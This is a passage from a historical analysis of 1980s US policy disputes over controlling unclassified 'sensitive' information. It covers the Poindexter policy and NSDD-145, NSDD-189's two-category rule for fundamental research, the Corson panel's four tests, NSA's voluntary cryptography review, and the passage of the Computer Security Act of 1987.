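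The space shuttle, which Soviet designers had studied in open NASA reports, is a difficult case for having only two categories. Supporters can fairly reply that the panel was talking about science, whereas the shuttle reports were engineering for a particular vehicle, and that NASA should have had the most valuable ones classified or never released them. But Richardson's principle covered all unclassified technical information, including engineering. It also doesn't help officials decide which reports to classify, the decision that mattered in the shuttle case.

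### Librarians

The American Library Association (ALA) read the Poindexter policy as permission to withhold information. In *Washington Hotline*, a column from the association's Washington office, Henderson told college librarians that the new guidelines gave agencies authority to restrict the release of a broad range of unclassified information. The policy did not legally go that far, but libraries depend on what agencies choose to send them, so librarians had reason to care how an agency head would interpret the word "disclosure".

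Critics of the policy had a fuller chance to respond on 28 May 1987, when the National Commission on Libraries and Information Science, a federal advisory body, held a hearing at the Library of Congress. By then Carlucci had withdrawn the policy, but NSDD-145 still stood. Sandra Peterson of Yale University spoke for the ALA's Government Documents Round Table, whose members look after federal publications. She said that much of what the government collects, produces and publishes fell within the proposed definition of sensitive information. Her group believed the American public should have access to all unclassified government information, in any format.

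According to the introduction to the published hearing, quoted in Free Government Information's *Hearing On Sensitive But Not Classified Information (1987)*, librarians generally wanted the government to classify sensitive material, while government and defense officials generally did not. The officials preferred that librarians use some judgment about releasing such material to foreign nationals, which would slow its passage to the Soviet bloc. They said classifying it would cost everyone time and money and would keep it from Americans too.

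The officials were right that a discreet word at the reference desk leaves an American reader free to see a report that classification would keep from him. But a librarian asked for the report on turbine alloys would have to find out the reader's nationality, guess why he wanted it, and judge whether the alloys mattered to a weapon. Her profession regarded the first two as none of her business, and she had no training for the third. She, not the government, would be responsible for any mistake. The FBI was asking something similar of some librarians through its Library Awareness Program.

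The librarians preferred classification partly because officials would then do the work and take the blame. Their preference is therefore a weaker argument for openness than it looks. It fits Peterson's position only if officials, once they have to classify the material themselves, decide that most of it is not worth the effort.

### The database companies and their visitors

Database companies had the same problem as librarians, but they also stood to lose money. When Diane Fountaine told the Information Industry Association's convention in November 1986 that the only question was where the controls would go, members pressed her for details. Jack Simpson of Mead Data Central said in *Making waves* that they had all wanted to know how to turn customers away, at home or overseas, and how anyone could expect them "to police the systems".

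A rule with only two categories suited the database companies. A company whose files contain only published material can obey the classification laws by doing nothing. Under a rule about "sensitive" material, it would have to check every item against a definition that covered almost everything, and then check each customer. Dialog alone had 80,000 customers. Simpson told the House that the new policies threatened "to bring this industry to a halt". This was a businessman's estimate and probably a high one, given the Pentagon's assurances that the policies affected only its own databases. He did not object to controls on classified data.

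Mead also promised its subscribers confidentiality. In May 1986 its general counsel, Gerald Yung, told Schrage that the company would be "sensitive to national security requests" but knew of no inquiries so far. Roger Summit of Dialog said he did not know what authority the government would use.

On 25 February 1987, Berman told Jack Brooks's subcommittee that CIA and NSA officials had begun visiting database operators to discuss possible restrictions on information or subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Subpoena Poindexter to Explain Curbs on Data* (1987). In Goldberg's *The National Guards* (1987), an article for the magazine *Omni*, Mead said that a team of Air Force agents and officials from the CIA and the FBI had asked for its subscribers' names and what it would do if the government imposed restrictions. Goldberg reported that Mead then removed all the unclassified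 technical data that the government had supplied and dropped the NTIS database altogether to avoid risking a confrontation.

The two accounts name different agencies, perhaps because they describe different visits. It seems fairly certain that visits took place, since one account comes from a company that had little to gain by inventing them. Mead's reason for dropping NTIS is less certain, because Goldberg names no one at the company as his source for it and is careless elsewhere, such as when he writes that Weinberger signed NSDD-145.

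If he is right about the reason, the episode is the clearest case of the harm that critics feared. Donald Latham assured Goldberg that the definition of sensitive information was "just a guideline, just an advisory" and gave the Pentagon no right to enter private records. That was true, but Mead's subscribers still lost the NTIS abstracts, even though no one had ordered their removal. The removal also did little to hinder the Soviets, who could search the same abstracts on another service or order reports from NTIS.

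The trade association did much to bring the critics together. Kenneth Allen, its vice president for government relations, told Schrage that he recognized legitimate security concerns but thought it dangerous for the government "to censor or restrict the flow of information". By that summer he was assembling a group of member companies to deal with the issue and planning a seminar with speakers from the ACLU and the ALA. The companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, but librarians, who did not, made the same complaint about policing customers.

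### The civil libertarians

Berman's argument was legal, so it did not depend on who was right about Soviet gains. He argued that a broad and vague definition would lead officials to restrict more and more information, and that citizens would have no way to overturn their decisions. In Brooks's subcommittee he called the result a "militarization of the information process".

The officials' own statements supported his point about vagueness. In June 1985 Latham said that sensitive information might include anything from crop forecasts to personnel records. In September he told Brooks's committee that information unrelated to national security was outside his group's responsibilities. Thirteen months later the Poindexter policy covered such information again. The Office of Technology Assessment compared these statements and concluded that the definition could apply to almost any information,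 even information already published. Vagueness matters most when people obey out of caution, as Mead apparently did, because a company that is unsure what the rules cover will restrict more than they require.

On redress, Berman argued that nobody could hold NSA to account for its decisions because it had no public charter. This was slightly off target, since the policy left agency heads, not NSA, to decide what was sensitive. A reader who wanted a document from an agency's own files could still file a FOIA request and sue if the agency refused. But a Nexis subscriber had no remedy, because Mead was a private company that could drop any file it liked, and no official had made a decision for a court to review. The ACLU's worry about redress was therefore better founded for private databases than for the government records that the policy was mainly about.

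Representative Glenn English of Oklahoma asked whether the First Amendment simply forbade the government to control privately owned, unclassified information. The cases that the Office of Technology Assessment collected are less clear-cut. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA employee. Two appeals court decisions, one before *Snepp* and one after, suggested that such an agreement might not bind someone whose information was unclassified. Both appeals court decisions fit the two-category view well, although neither concerned scientific research.

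The case of a company called Edler points the other way. Edler had helped French firms with tape-wrapping techniques, which had both civilian and military uses, after the government refused it an export license. A federal appeals court accepted that the arms export law could cover unclassified technical data of this kind, but read the law narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. The data had to relate "in a significant fashion" to an item on the government's list of munitions, and the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that someone intended a prohibited use.

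On this evidence, the Constitution did not require all information to be either classified or open. The government could control some unclassified information, at least where Congress had passed a law and the courts could limit it to a definite class of information. The Poindexter definition had no statute behind it and no such limit. Berman therefore had a strong case against that policy, but a weaker one against every possible middle category.

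### NSDD-189

Reagan had adopted the two-category rule for fundamental research a year before Poindexter's policy. He signed NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), four days after the twelve presidents sent their letter.

The two-category policy came out of an interagency study of secrecy in research, which Reagan asked his science office to lead after the Corson panel reported in 1982. Officials classified the study, so universities had no part in it. The report was due in March 1983 but did not appear. Newsletters predicted new controls on "sensitive fundamental research", amounting to a fourth level of classification below Confidential. Pentagon sources later told the Office of Technology Assessment that the department had considered a fourth level at the time, but for military operational data and advanced technology,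 not fundamental research. In May 1984, Edith Martin, a senior Pentagon research official, unexpectedly released a draft of what became NSDD-189.

Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, "the mechanism for control" is classification. An agency must decide whether work needs classifying before it awards a grant or contract, and must periodically review its existing awards. If the work is unclassified, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

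Suppose a university physicist is offered federal money to study how metals behave at high temperatures. The agency may classify the project at the start, in which case she can decline the money, or classify it later if a review finds that the work has become dangerous. If the agency leaves the work unclassified, it may not tell her to keep Hungarians out of her seminar unless a statute gives it that power.

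The rule covers much less than the critics of SBU wanted. It applies only to federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. It would not have protected Nexis or a contractor's report on a finished engine. Within its scope, though, it should have overridden the Poindexter policy, because a policy issued by the President's national security adviser is not a statute. An agency that used the "sensitive" label to withhold a university's unclassified results would have violated the President's own directive.

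Critics at the time concentrated on the exception for statutes. Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, stressed in his covering memorandum that the directive "preserves the ability of the agencies to control unclassified information" where a statute gave them that authority. *Making waves* called the exception a loophole. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, complained that the memorandum did not mention the value of openness or the need for caution. The statutes people had in mind were the export control laws, which the government had used against the scientific meetings.

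Calling the exception for statutes a "loophole" is a little unfair, since a president cannot cancel an act of Congress by directive and the rule needed some such exception. Its effect depended on how broadly agencies interpreted the statutes, and on that point the critics soon got some of what they wanted. In 1986 the Commerce Department exempted fundamental research, as the directive defined it, from its export regulations, which closed much of the gap for that department.

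The directive's definition of fundamental research left a way around the rule. Research counts as fundamental if its results are ordinarily published, so a university that signs a contract giving the sponsor control over publication takes the work outside the directive. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most universities were reluctant to do classified research, but that many would accept contract terms that restricted it in the same way. The Pentagon had planned for such contracts. In October 1984 Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research, promised not to restrict the publication of fundamental research, and he counted nearly all campus work as fundamental. He made an exception for rare projects likely to reveal the performance of military systems or a manufacturing technique "unique and critical to defense", where the restrictions would be written into the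 contract. Some research was therefore neither classified nor open, because the university and its sponsor had agreed to restrict publication.

NSDD-189 still appears to be in force in 2026. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in a November 2001 letter that it would remain in effect, and there is no public sign that any president has withdrawn it since. Most of the recent activity falls under its exception for statutes. According to the Association of American Universities, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 bars Pentagon funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with organizations on the government's Section 1286 list. The act for fiscal 2026 extended the limits on such collaboration. These laws control whom researchers may work with, whereas the 1980s dispute was mostly about who could read the results.

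The executive branch has also added measures. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced new steps, under a memorandum on "Fundamental Research Security", against foreign influence and intellectual property theft in research the department funds. In August the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) called for protecting "sensitive" science and technology "without unduly slowing the pace of innovation", and Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) highlighted its call for "novel security solutions". If any such solution limits how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, NSDD-189 requires a statute to authorize it. A president could change that rule by signing a new directive, as Reagan did to create it.

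### Would officials simply classify more?

The most serious objection to the two-way rule is that it may produce more secrecy. An official with a worrying report and only two choices may well decide that it is safer to classify, since the test of expected damage is easy to meet. A report that a middle category would have kept from a few foreign readers then becomes unavailable to nearly everyone, as the defense officials told the library commission.

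Critics of NSDD-189 feared that more agencies would acquire the power to classify, and that more scientists would have to sign the lifetime agreements that went with access to secrets. By the end of 1985, more than 290,000 people had signed such agreements and had submitted more than 14,000 speeches and articles for official review. Defense Department officials replied that there was no evidence the department was overusing classification.

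The usual reply to the objection is that it is good that classifying information is a nuisance. An official has to meet the requirements of Reagan's executive order, the agency has to pay for safes, guards and clearances, and a classified project usually has to leave campus. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that officials preferred contract restrictions to a fourth level of classification because contracts were cheaper and less likely to provoke protest. A "sensitive" stamp would have cost agencies even less, and readers, librarians and companies would have borne most of the expense. Reagan's order also barred the classification of most basic research, while the Poindexter policy set no comparable limit on the "sensitive" label.

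Which argument is right depends on whether the reports in a middle category would otherwise have been classified or released. In a hypothetical example, an agency reviews 1,000 reports a year and, with only two choices, classifies 50 and releases 950. Given a "sensitive" label as well, it classifies 20 and labels 200. Thirty reports that would have been secret are now available to anyone who meets the label's conditions, and 170 that would have been open are now restricted to those people. Supporters of a middle category tend to have the 30 in mind, and opponents the 170. Something like this imbalance is likely if labeling is much easier than classifying, because agencies have far more harmless reports than dangerous ones.

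The SPIE meetings offer a little evidence for both sides. In 1982, when the government relied on warnings, about 100 papers were withdrawn, many of which proved harmless. In April 1985, two weeks before another SPIE meeting, the Pentagon objected to a special session of 43 papers. The Pentagon and the organizers compromised, and 28 of the papers were presented in closed sessions to people who had been screened and had signed an agreement on handling export-controlled data. For those admitted, this was clearly better than the cancellation the Pentagon had first demanded. Whether it was better than a strict choice between classified and open depends on how many of the 43 papers the Pentagon would have classified, which was never tested.

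The reply is also stronger for some agencies than for others. At the Department of Agriculture or the National Bureau of Standards, classifying a report meant unfamiliar rules and expense, so an official with a weak case would probably have left it unclassified. NSA already had vaults, guards and cleared staff, and could classify one more report at almost no extra expense. Brooks told the House that the agency had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". He was arguing for keeping NSA away from civilian computers, but his remark also gives reason to doubt that a two-category rule would restrain the agency.

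## The case for a narrow category between the two

If a "sensitive" label tends to cover many more harmless reports than dangerous ones, one remedy is to define it so narrowly that harmless reports cannot qualify. A panel of the National Academies proposed such a category in September 1982, four years before Poindexter's definition. Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, chaired the panel, and the Defense Department was one of its sponsors. The members wanted no restrictions on the great majority of university research and classification for a small amount of it. They also saw "a few gray areas" of sensitive research between the two, for which they considered classification unsuitable.

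The panel dealt with universities, mostly with government-funded research, so its proposal would not have covered Nexis or NTIS. But the proposal did set criteria that research had to meet before anyone could restrict it, which Poindexter's definition did not do for information in general.

### What the panel learned about leakage

In January 1982 Frank Carlucci, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Science* that the Soviets were exploiting scientific exchanges in "a highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort." The National Academies quoted this charge when introducing the panel's work. To find out how much the Soviets had gained, the whole panel heard secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and an interagency committee on technology transfer. Six members received fuller briefings and wrote a separate report, which exists in classified and unclassified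 versions.

Intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that Soviet and East European intelligence services, working openly and secretly, had acquired about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that reached the Soviet Union. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organizations. According to Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, only "a small percentage" came through scientists and students. The panel asked every American intelligence agency whether academic sources had damaged national security, and none offered specific evidence that they had.

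The agencies described incidents in which visiting scientists from the Eastern bloc had studied subjects outside their agreed fields, spent suspiciously long hours in libraries, or tried to evade the limits on their travel. In one or two cases a visitor had done something clearly illegal. The panel could not connect any of these incidents to an improvement in a Soviet weapon.

The lack of proof that open scientific communication did harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the panel admitted. To show that a leak did harm, an analyst has to establish that the Soviets sought the information, obtained it, absorbed it into their own technology and built something better as a result. American agencies knew a good deal about Soviet efforts to get information but very little about the later steps, and the interagency committee had begun work only in late 1981. However, the same agencies had documented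 some significant losses through other channels and none through open scientific communication, and that contrast is better evidence than the lack of proof alone.

The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill of making a process work, than about published papers. In manufacturing, a scientific idea may be useless without that skill. People rarely learn it from an article or a short conversation, but they can learn it by working beside an expert for months. If this is right, a foreign researcher who joins a laboratory is a greater risk than one who reads its abstracts, and the later plans to restrict databases addressed the lesser risk.

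Intelligence officials also expected Soviet collectors to turn to universities as other sources closed. The panel declined to endorse the forecast but thought the government might need to reassess the danger later.

### Four tests

Under the rule that the National Academies panel recommended, the government could restrict university research only if it involved a technology that met all of these conditions:

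1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that could also supply it has controls as secure as the American ones.

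The National Academies panel gave two examples of research that should stay free. Work on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly, but the members saw no way for it to produce a significant military advantage. The science of aerodynamic design obviously mattered to the military, but it was mature and changed slowly. (The performance of a particular fighter is a different matter. The panel wanted officials to classify the properties of actual weapons that would help an enemy counter them.)

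The category is narrow because research must meet every condition to fall within it, whereas Poindexter's definition required only possible harm to any one of a long list of government interests. The condition about other sources also requires officials to consider whether a restriction would keep the information from the Soviets at all, the question on which the mosaic argument was weakest.

### One project and its contract

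The panel's clearest example of a gray area was part of microelectronics. Suppose that in 1983 a professor has a Defense Department contract to develop a way of etching finer lines into silicon wafers. New methods in this field reach factories quickly, so the project meets the condition on speed. It also meets the condition on use, because the chips are used in both civilian and military electronics and the professor is working on a production technique.

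The advantage to the Soviets is harder to judge. American intelligence agencies had reported that the Soviet bloc already had hundreds of pieces of Western chip-making equipment, including etchers, and thought that this equipment, if combined, could meet all Soviet military needs in microelectronics. On that evidence, a process that only matches current commercial practice would give the Soviets little, and the professor should be free to publish it. A process well ahead of current practice might qualify for the narrow category if Soviet factories could adopt it soon.

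The officials would then have to look abroad. Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to COCOM, the informal group through which Western countries coordinated their export controls. If a Swiss laboratory with weaker controls had the same process, the American project would not meet the condition on sources, so it would not be restricted.

Suppose it passes. The panel wanted the government to consider classification if research would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, but this professor is developing a general method. The government may therefore put two terms in her contract and no others:

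- Citizens of designated countries may not take part in the project. A Hungarian student may still enroll in her courses and enter her building, because the panel saw the danger in long immersion in a project and not in casual observation. The government may ask the university to report such a student's attempts to join, but may not require it to monitor anyone.
- She must send a manuscript to the contract officer when she sends it to a journal. If she submits it on 1 March, the officer has until 30 April to ask for changes, perhaps the removal of the exact gas mixture. She can refuse and publish anyway, unless the government lawfully classifies the work.

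The panel preferred restrictions written into a research contract to export regulations because a professor could see and negotiate the terms before accepting the money. Export regulations could in principle cover lectures, seminars and conversations with visitors, and the panel thought enforcing them on a campus was impractical. Classifying the research would have driven it off most campuses.

These controls are mild and depend heavily on goodwill. The panel said experience suggested that researchers and contract managers could almost always settle disagreements by discussion. But a researcher who wants another grant may find it hard to refuse a request from the people who award it, so the right to publish may be weaker in practice than in the contract.

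Officials may also stretch written limits. The Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Congress had ordered for use in export control, ran to about 700 pages by 1982. The National Academies panel found that a recent draft included samarium cobalt magnets and methods for making microwave tubes in volume, which ordinary industry used in several parts of the world. The panel's own conditions are harder to stretch than a list that officials can keep adding to, but a cautious official could still read "significant" and "near-term" broadly. The panel knew that agencies were short of people who could make technical judgments, and it wrote of visas and exchanges: "When in doubt the safe way is to deny an application."

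Agencies did not keep adequate records of how often they used export controls on research results or classified a project unexpectedly, so nobody could tell how much harm the controls did. As a safeguard, the panel wanted the government to record and tabulate every contractual restriction it placed on research, so that any growth in the category would at least be visible.

### The Pentagon's power to withhold technical data

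A year after the panel reported, Congress created a middle category with written limits. Section 1217 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1984 let the secretary of defense withhold the department's own export-controlled technical data, except data that the export regulations already allowed people to send abroad under a general license or an exemption.

The secretary delegated the decisions within the department under a November 1984 directive, which let American contractors obtain the data if they certified their business purpose and accepted the export laws. A small company in Ohio that wants to bid on a fuel pump for a military jet can therefore get the drawings, while a German competitor or a newspaper cannot. The legal basis is firm, because FOIA exempts records that another statute allows an agency to withhold. Nobody seems to have published a count of the documents affected.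 The power remains in the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

The category's limits are looser than the panel's. An official need not show that the Soviet Union, or anyone else, would gain an advantage soon, or that the data are unavailable elsewhere. The category's size also depends on export regulations that other departments write. In 1983 the State Department's rules defined technical data to include any unclassified information that "can be used, or be adapted for use" in making or repairing anything on its munitions list. The judges in the Edler case observed that the basic principles of the diesel engine would qualify, since the list included military trucks (Pierce 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

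The category's dependence on export regulations can also make it smaller. Knezo found in 2003 that both sets of regulations excluded fundamental research, so the Pentagon's power to withhold information under section 1217 should not cover it either. This middle category has held up fairly well, partly because an agency can withhold its own engineering drawings without requiring anything of librarians or database companies.

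### Reviewing cryptography papers

The NSA's arrangement with cryptographers had no basis in statute. It grew out of a dispute that began in 1977, when an NSA employee, writing as a private member of the IEEE, warned the institute that presenting papers on codes at a symposium might break the arms export law. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded, in a nonbinding internal opinion, that using the export rules to restrain private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

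Inman, then director of the NSA, feared that published research would help foreign governments strengthen their codes or find weaknesses in American ones. At his request, the American Council on Education formed the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The group rejected an NSA proposal to make review compulsory, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

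*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a voluntary review system recommended in 1981. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to submit their papers, and authors and publishers could ignore the agency's advice.

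The arrangement was voluntary, but researchers agreed to it under some pressure. Landau recounted in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that Inman had warned that the agency might seek legislation if it could not reach an agreement with them.

By the time the Corson panel reported, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the system. It thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. But Pierce argued in 1984 that the system had failed, quoting a 1982 book which said that its intended users had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 in at most two years suggests real participation. Some of this may reflect a few cooperative institutions, such as MIT, which routinely sent its cryptography papers to the agency anyway. There is no comparable count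 for later years, and it is unclear when authors stopped using the system.

Neither side was content with voluntary review. NSA officials feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage before they could respond. George Davida, a computer scientist and the study group's only dissenter, thought voluntary review could become a first step toward compulsory review. He also argued that weak codes in private business were the greater danger to national security, and that restraining research would keep them weak.

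The government still had a compulsory power alongside the voluntary one. In July 1986 three Israeli scientists applied for an American patent on a way for someone to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered them to keep the invention secret, although they had already lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. Colleagues telephoned influential people, a *New York Times* reporter prepared a story, and the government lifted the order. Landau thought that the NSA, the agency with the most expertise in codes, had probably intervened to help the scientists.

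That fits the National Academies panel's explanation of why the system suited cryptography. The field was small, its researchers understood the military importance of their own results, and the NSA was unusually competent to judge them. The panel thought few other fields met these conditions and recommended copying the arrangement only in those that did.

### Why Reagan's directive left out the gray area

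In NSDD-189, Reagan's staff cited Corson's study for its finding that universities were a minor source of leakage. They did not mention the gray area, and according to *Making waves* the directive "allowed for no shadings" between open and classified research.

Convenience is probably part of the explanation, because a program officer can see whether a project is classified but would need intelligence about Soviet factories and foreign laboratories to apply the panel's conditions. The Pentagon also needed a gray area less than the panel supposed, since it had its own contract restrictions for sensitive campus projects.

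The panel's contract would have barred certain foreigners from an unclassified project while leaving the university free to publish. Read literally, the directive forbids that bar if the project is fundamental research, because the bar restricts how the work is conducted. The Pentagon's harsher contracts fell outside the directive because they controlled publication itself. They were therefore easier to use than the panel's contract, and they lacked the four conditions, 60-day limit and count that would have restrained the sponsor. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a Congressional Research Service study (Shea 2003), later described federal policy in similar terms, with classification for fundamental research and a combination of mechanisms for advanced technology.

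### Defenders and critics

The panel's admirers liked its report mainly as a defense of openness. Science for Peace, a scientists' organization, said the panel had rejected much of the Pentagon's argument and proposed less stringent procedures for a narrowly defined area. The panel called its strategy "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country would stay ahead by inventing faster than its rivals could copy. It cited the transistor, whose designers had helped create American superiority in electronics by sharing their knowledge freely in the early 1950s. Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the preface that success in turning such principles into government action was "by no means assured".

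Critics objected to the gray area for different reasons. In 1982, a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors protested against the cryptography review and other government restrictions, which it considered serious infringements of academic freedom. Harold Shapiro, a member of the National Academies panel, agreed with its recommendations but noted in a separate comment to its report that the panel had taken the government's general attitude toward classification for granted. This was a fair point, since a gray area defined as whatever lies just below classification will move whenever officials change their minds about what to classify.

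Universities had the more practical complaint that the federal government was still restricting academic work. The panel had hoped its recommendations would lead the government to set up a suitable group to work on the problem. The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, from a 1985 Harvard study, mentioned that hope and reported that officials still justified most of the restrictions on grounds of national security.

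## How Congress answered: the 1987 withdrawal and the Computer Security Act

Congress responded to the dispute with a law on federal computer security and adopted none of the Corson panel's conditions. The law began in 1985 as a bill about staff training and grew into a rival to NSDD-145. Its definition of "sensitive" is about as broad as Poindexter's, but it gives officials no new power to withhold the information it covers.

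### A training bill grows

Dan Glickman's H.R. 2889, the Computer Security and Training Act of 1985, targeted careless and dishonest employees. An American Bar Association survey of computer crime had found that insiders were the most likely offenders. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, had directed interviews with people convicted of computer fraud in federal agencies. Nearly all had known about their workplace's security measures, and most had thought them weak, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. GAO found adequate training at only two of the 25 systems it surveyed. Glickman's bill would have required NBS to write training guidelines and agencies to hold regular courses.

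Jack Brooks and his Committee on Government Operations gave the bill its larger purpose. Brooks testified on NSDD-145 in June 1985, and that autumn his committee, which shared jurisdiction over the bill, rewrote it. Representative George Brown told colleagues in June 1986 that the new version provided "a civil alternative" at NBS to Latham's committee. The CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986) includes his statement as an attachment. Brown thought a central authority on computer security was long overdue, but that the directive's version "heavily favors the military".

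GAO's opinion was also mixed. In testimony summarized in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), it called the directive a positive step but complained that it left out sensitive information unrelated to national security. GAO also wanted the administration to define the information the directive did cover. Sixteen months later Poindexter's policy widened the coverage and supplied a definition. The wider coverage met a need, but GAO had not asked for the Defense Department to be in charge of it.

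NSA opposed the bill. In the June 1986 memorandum, a CIA legislative official wrote that the agency's strategy "continues to be one of delay in the hope that time will run out". NSA wanted the House Armed Services Committee to ask to consider the bill, which would have taken several more weeks. The budget office preferred that the CIA not seek an exemption for its own computers, because every improvement to the bill would make it harder for the administration to oppose it. At a Republican aide's request, the official instead drafted a paragraph for the minority's statement to help the CIA argue later that the bill's planning rules did not apply to it.

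At the end of the session, the bill's sponsors brought it to the House floor under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill did not get. Congress adjourned on 18 October 1986, and Poindexter issued his policy eleven days later. There is no evidence that he waited for the adjournment, but when members returned in January they had a much better argument for the bill than before.

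### The hearings of February 1987

Glickman and Brooks introduced H.R. 145 on 6 January 1987, the opening day of the new Congress. Brooks's subcommittee held a hearing on 25 February, and two subcommittees of the science committee held another the next day.

At Brooks's hearing, Milton Socolar, special assistant to the head of GAO, described how the government had steadily widened its controls (Socolar, 1987, *The Computer Security Act of 1987*). It first kept products such as advanced computers from the Soviet bloc, and in 1983 Congress let the Pentagon withhold technical data about such products. NSDD-145 and the Poindexter policy then extended the controls to a broad range of information unrelated to national security. Socolar said that the open-ended definition of sensitive information, together with decision-making dominated by the Defense Department and NSA, gave the military a "worrisome"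 degree of control over civilian information.

Socolar also made a criticism that applied equally to H.R. 145 and the policy. Neither set rules for who could lawfully read a file, but he thought it "inevitable" that labeling files as sensitive would limit access to them. Suppose an agency lets any researcher with a terminal search a file of soil surveys. Once it labels the file sensitive, its security officer needs a list of authorized users, and a researcher who is not on the list cannot get in until somebody adds her, even though nobody decided to exclude her. Socolar gave no example of this, but his prediction was reasonable.

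Socolar supported the bill but wanted it to declare that it did not change what the public could obtain under FOIA. He also suggested that before labeling a system sensitive, an agency give public notice, explain its reasons and any restrictions it planned, and invite comments.

Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, testified on 26 February that Poindexter's definition was "totally inclusionary". He argued that if it covered all civilian data, the policy applied to the same files as the Brooks Act and the Privacy Act, so either the policy conflicted with those laws or one had to override the other. GAO's lawyer Raymond Wyrsch had made much the same point in 1985, when he said that nobody could say conclusively what agencies should do if they received inconsistent guidance.

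Kammer said that NBS and NSA had "worked well together", that NSA had skills his bureau was unlikely to acquire, and that the bill would remove the potential for conflict. He did not claim that any conflict had occurred yet. He had an interest in the bill, which would give his agency more authority, just as Latham and Odom were defending theirs. But the Commerce Department had opposed the 1985 bill as unnecessary, arguing that NBS already had the powers it needed. By February 1987 Kammer was telling Congress that a new bill with a larger role for NBS complemented the work of the two agencies. The Poindexter policy is the most likely reason for the change.

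Banks, which had no stake in Nexis or NTIS, supported the bill for a different reason. In 1986 NSA had announced that from 1988 it would stop certifying products based on the Data Encryption Standard, the published code that banks used, and would supply its own secret designs. A security manager from BankAmerica testified that this had slowed the development of encryption in the financial industry. His colleague, who chaired the American Bankers Association's data security committee, wanted the bill's proposed advisory board to give companies a formal way to raise such matters with the government.

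### Carlucci withdraws the policy

Frank Carlucci rescinded NTISSP No. 2 on 16 March, the day before Brooks held another hearing. On the day of the hearing, Howard Baker, Reagan's new chief of staff, wrote to Brooks that the White House "has moved promptly to rescind the policy directive", according to Physics Today's *White House cancels controls on databases* (1987). Baker did not mention the scientists, librarians and companies that had opposed the directive.

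Poindexter had signed the policy, but at the hearing he gave Brooks no account of it and invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. He had done the same before committees investigating the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Carlucci, Malcolm Baldrige and William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, testified that they would work with Congress on a compromise between H.R. 145 and NSDD-145.

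Accounts differ on how much the Iran-Contra scandal had to do with the withdrawal. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote that the withdrawal resulted "in part" from the opposition at the February hearings and followed negotiations with the committees handling the bill. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed it to protests from scientists, civil libertarians and businesses. Neither mentioned the scandal. Physics Today suggested that Reagan's shrewder advisers had judged new controls on unclassified information too dangerous to pursue. The Tower Commission, which investigated the affair for Reagan, had just criticized the administration's obsession with secrecy and its poor procedures for hearing challenges to new policies. Poindexter had issued the withdrawn policy without public announcement, which made it an obvious example of both.

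A congressional committee is inclined to credit its own hearings, and *Physics Today*'s account of what the advisers thought was a guess. The sequence of events helps a little in judging between them. Critics had objected since November 1986, but the White House kept the policy in place for four months. During that time Poindexter lost his job, Carlucci replaced him, the Tower Commission reported on 26 February and Baker arrived the next day. The scandal probably explains why the White House gave way in March.

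Carlucci dropped the definition, which critics had attacked most, and kept NSDD-145, including NSA's authority over security standards. Iran-Contra does not explain that choice. It looks like an opening concession in a negotiation over the bill, made the day before he had to testify. The administration's position in Congress had also weakened, because Democrats now controlled the Senate as well as the House. Without Iran-Contra, the bill would probably have overridden the policy within a year or so, unless Reagan had vetoed it. On this reading, the opposition was enough to end the policy, and the scandal mostly affected the timing.

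Congress kept working on the bill despite the withdrawal. On 12 May the budget director, James Miller, wrote to the committee that the administration would support a bill under which NBS treated NSA's technical guidelines as advisory and agencies could ask the President to review a standard. The committee's bill let the President disapprove or modify a standard but barred him from delegating that power, so no national security adviser could exercise it for him. The House passed the bill in June and the Senate in December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

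### What NBS and NSA each received

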